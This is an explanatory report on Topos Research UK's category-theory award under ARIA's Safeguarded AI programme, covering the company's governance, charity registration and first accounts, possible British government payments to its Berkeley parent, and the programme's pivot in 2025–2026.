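A proof about a model is only as useful as the model. A power grid is hard to model in any single mathematical language because voltages vary continuously, switches are either on or off, and the weather is partly random. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, its current director, Nora Ammann, argues that choosing one existing language would limit what the tools could do. ARIA therefore wants a common foundation in which people can express and combine many languages. Ammann calls category theory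 ARIA's "bet" for this foundation, because so many modelling languages already consist of diagrams of related objects. The hope is to repeat the success of the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases.

### The Topos award

ARIA chose 22 projects to work on the theory, most of them at universities. David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK leads one, "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI". ARIA's page about the theory teams, *Safeguarded AI*, lists Owen Lynch, Sophie Libkind and David Spivak as team members at Topos. The fifth member, James Fairbanks of the University of Florida, also worked with Topos on robotics.

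The theory uses double categories, which have two kinds of arrows. One kind describes how parts connect to form a larger system. The other compares systems, such as a detailed model and a simpler one. Rules linking the two kinds let a comparison of the parts carry over to the whole. For example, engineers modelling a power grid might replace the detailed model of each power station with a simpler one. If they show that every replacement is faithful and that the connections match, they can conclude that the simpler model of the grid is faithful too, without comparing the two grid models from scratch.

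Myers's team wants experts, software and the people affected by an AI system to be able to design a model of its surroundings together, in a form that others can audit. The team also plans to:

- add formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system is safe and reliable
- study when one model can stand in for another if the system mixes continuous change with discrete steps
- develop file formats for storing and working with models
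- prepare the theory for use by other teams in the programme

ARIA's descriptions of the award give no amount or dates. The UK company had no net assets at the start of fiscal 2025, so the money probably started to arrive that year. The whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Topos may have a second ARIA award that is not on the list of 22 projects, which covers only theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals dated 11 February, invited bids to build the software and its human interface. Topos's CatColab, an online tool for building formal models together, would suit that call well. An award for CatColab would help explain why British agencies seem to owe money to Berkeley. Fong told FreakTakes that Topos would also "love" to work on ARIA's climate tipping points programme.

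### Who controls Topos Research UK

*Company Overview for TOPOS RESEARCH UK (15823588)*, from Companies House, lists Topos Research UK as a private company limited by guarantee, without share capital, formed on 8 July 2024. Instead of shareholders, such a company has members, who promise to contribute a fixed sum, often £1, if it closes with debts. Many British charities use this form.

Topos Institute mistakenly calls the company a "non-profit PLC" on its website. A PLC is a public limited company, which has shares and can offer them to the public.

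Ilyas Khan and Anton de Piro D'Amico Inguanez have been directors since the company was formed, according to Companies House. Fong joined them on the board in February 2025, and Timothy Hosgood has been company secretary since August 2024. Khan and Fong also lead the Berkeley institute. De Piro is not listed among the directors, officers and highly paid staff on Berkeley's fiscal 2024 tax return.

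Directors run such a company, but its members can remove a director by a simple majority and change the company's rules by a three-quarters majority. The list of officers does not show who the members are.

Topos's website describes the two organisations as "legally independent", while the auditors call the British one a "wholly-owned subsidiary". Both can be right, because a company that another organisation controls is still a separate legal person with its own debts and duties. The British company has no shares, so the auditors must mean that Berkeley controls it in some other way, most likely as its only member. The company's articles and register of members would be the best places to check this.

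Topos Research UK became a registered charity on 26 January 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance TOPOS RESEARCH UK*. It had adopted new articles 18 days earlier. The Commission's *Governing document TOPOS RESEARCH UK* gives its purposes as education and research in mathematics, computer science, and science and technology studies. These purposes are broad enough to cover AI safety, though they do not mention it.

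Charity trustees in England must act in their own charity's interests, even if a parent organisation appointed them. Berkeley therefore can't treat the company's money as its own. But the auditors still called the company wholly owned in May 2026, four months after it became a charity, so registration does not seem to have ended Berkeley's control. Khan and Fong sit on both boards and have duties to both organisations, which matters most when the two deal with each other. The company has a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest, but the charity register gives only the policy's title.

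### The UK company's first accounts

Topos Institute's consolidated accounts show the following results for the UK company in fiscal 2025.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Government grants and contracts | $582,279 |
| Grant from the Berkeley institute (inferred) | $96,125 |
| Other private gifts and grants | $75,339 |
| Miscellaneous income | $823 |
| Total income | $754,566 |
| Expenses | $630,615 |
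| Surplus | $123,951 |

The UK column shows private income as a single figure, $171,464. The split in the table comes from the combined accounts, where accountants remove payments between the two organisations to avoid double counting. They removed $96,125 from private income and the same amount from Berkeley's costs. Berkeley had recorded this $96,125 grant as a fundraising expense, which is an odd category for it. Without the grant, Topos spent only $3,618 on fundraising that year.

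Government money made up 77% of the company's income. The company's surplus was its entire reserve, enough for 2.4 months of spending at that year's rate. Without Berkeley's grant, the surplus would have been $27,826. The company held $80,533 in cash, which would have lasted less than seven weeks.

Running a second organisation also has costs that don't appear in the UK column. Berkeley and Oxford together spent $81,546 on legal fees in fiscal 2025, up from $18,739 the year before. Setting up the new company and preparing it for charity registration may explain part of the rise.

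### Does Berkeley also receive British money?

The consolidated accounts suggest that some British government money goes to Berkeley rather than to the UK company. At the end of September 2025, funders owed the two organisations $384,688 in grants, and the auditors attribute 50% of this, or about $192,000, to UK government agencies. Funders owed the UK company only $99,254 in total, so even if all of that was British government money, about $93,000 more must have been due to Berkeley. Rounding in the 50% figure could change this by about $2,000 either way.

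Berkeley's income is consistent with such payments. It received $1,183,063 from governments in fiscal 2025, of which about $924,000 came from US federal agencies. The other $259,000 could have come from Britain, an American state or another government. Depending on how much of it was British, Britain supplied between 21% and about 31% of Topos's total revenue that year. The higher figure is almost as much as the US federal government supplied.

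Direct payments from ARIA to Berkeley would also make practical sense. ARIA lists Spivak under Topos Research UK, but Spivak has been on Berkeley's payroll. If the UK company had paid Berkeley for its staff's time, the accountants should have removed that payment when they combined the books, but they removed only the grant from Berkeley to the UK company. So either ARIA paid Berkeley directly, or Berkeley covered any work its staff did on the project.

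The gap has other possible explanations. Berkeley may have sent bills on the UK company's behalf, so that the debt was recorded in the wrong column. Or a British university may have owed Berkeley money from a public grant, and the accounts may have counted the university as a government agency. In that case Berkeley would still be receiving British public money, but less directly.

The 50% figure could also be wrong. The notes to the accounts contain at least two other errors that look like leftover text. One describes the grants owed to Topos as US federal money that arrives through another organisation, although federal agencies owed only 20% of the total. Another says that Topos's taxable income passes to "each partner or member", which is wording for a partnership, not a charity. Direct British payments to Berkeley are therefore likely, but not certain. The UK company's accounts, which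 were due at Companies House by 8 April 2026, may help settle the question if they break down what funders owed it.

### How Safeguarded AI changed direction

In August 2025, 50 category theorists and software engineers working on the programme met in Bristol (Baez, 2025, *Safeguarded AI Meeting*). The plan was still to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning this required.

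ARIA dropped that part in the autumn. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI was improving faster than expected, so many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. He also thought it likely that no applicant would win the money. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to theory and tools, the part of the programme that funds Myers's project.

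Despite the extra money, ARIA removed all but a few theory teams from the main project and left those it removed free to pursue their own ideas. John Baez, a mathematician whose work underlies some of the programme, described the changes in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, a post on the Azimuth blog dated 20 November 2025. Before the cut, Myers had been responsible for combining all the teams' formalisms, which Baez called "a huge job". Three parts of the main project remained: software for programming with category theory, a set of example applications, and the double operadic theory of systems.

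The last of these is Myers's own theory, developed with Libkind. It is a general framework for building systems from smaller parts, so the new plan kept the work closest to Topos's award. Myers, Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page account of the whole approach by September 2026. Baez thought Lynch would help build the software. Lynch also belongs to an Oxford University team in the programme, so this work may not be part of the Topos award.

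Baez was not involved in the project and apologised in advance for any errors. ARIA's records partly support his account. By November 2025 ARIA had marked seven of the 22 theory projects as closed and the other 15, including Topos's, as active, and the labels were the same in August 2026. That is a much smaller cut than "all but a few", but a team could lose its place in the main project and still keep its contract. The labels are also only a rough guide to who is still involved. ARIA marked Jade Master's project as closed, yet Baez expected Master to build one of the example applications.

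In 2026, ARIA cancelled a planned funding round for uses such as power grids and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA said there would be "no changes to TA1 Creator contracts, funding, or objectives". TA1 is ARIA's name for the work on theory and tools, which includes the Topos award.

The programme still draws on Topos's ideas. Of the 17 works that Ammann recommends for further reading, three come from people at Topos: a textbook by Fong and Spivak, CatColab, and a 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on showing that a large system is stable by studying its parts.

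New money will be harder to get. Ammann described theory and tools as "fully funded" in May 2026, which leaves little room for further awards in those areas. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects and is still accepting applications for a few more. But it wants security software that is ready for real use and comes with machine-checked proofs, which is quite different from Topos's usual research.

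In September 2025, two months before ARIA announced the first change, Topos Institute was hiring a director of UK operations and a postdoctoral researcher for Oxford. The latest accounts end that month, so they don't show how the changes affected the company's income. The $2.36 million in conditional grants that Topos then held probably included the rest of the ARIA award, because that money was due within two years and the programme had just over two years left. When the programme ends in late 2027, the UK company will have to shrink unless it replaces the ARIA funding, which made up about three quarters of its income in fiscal 2025.
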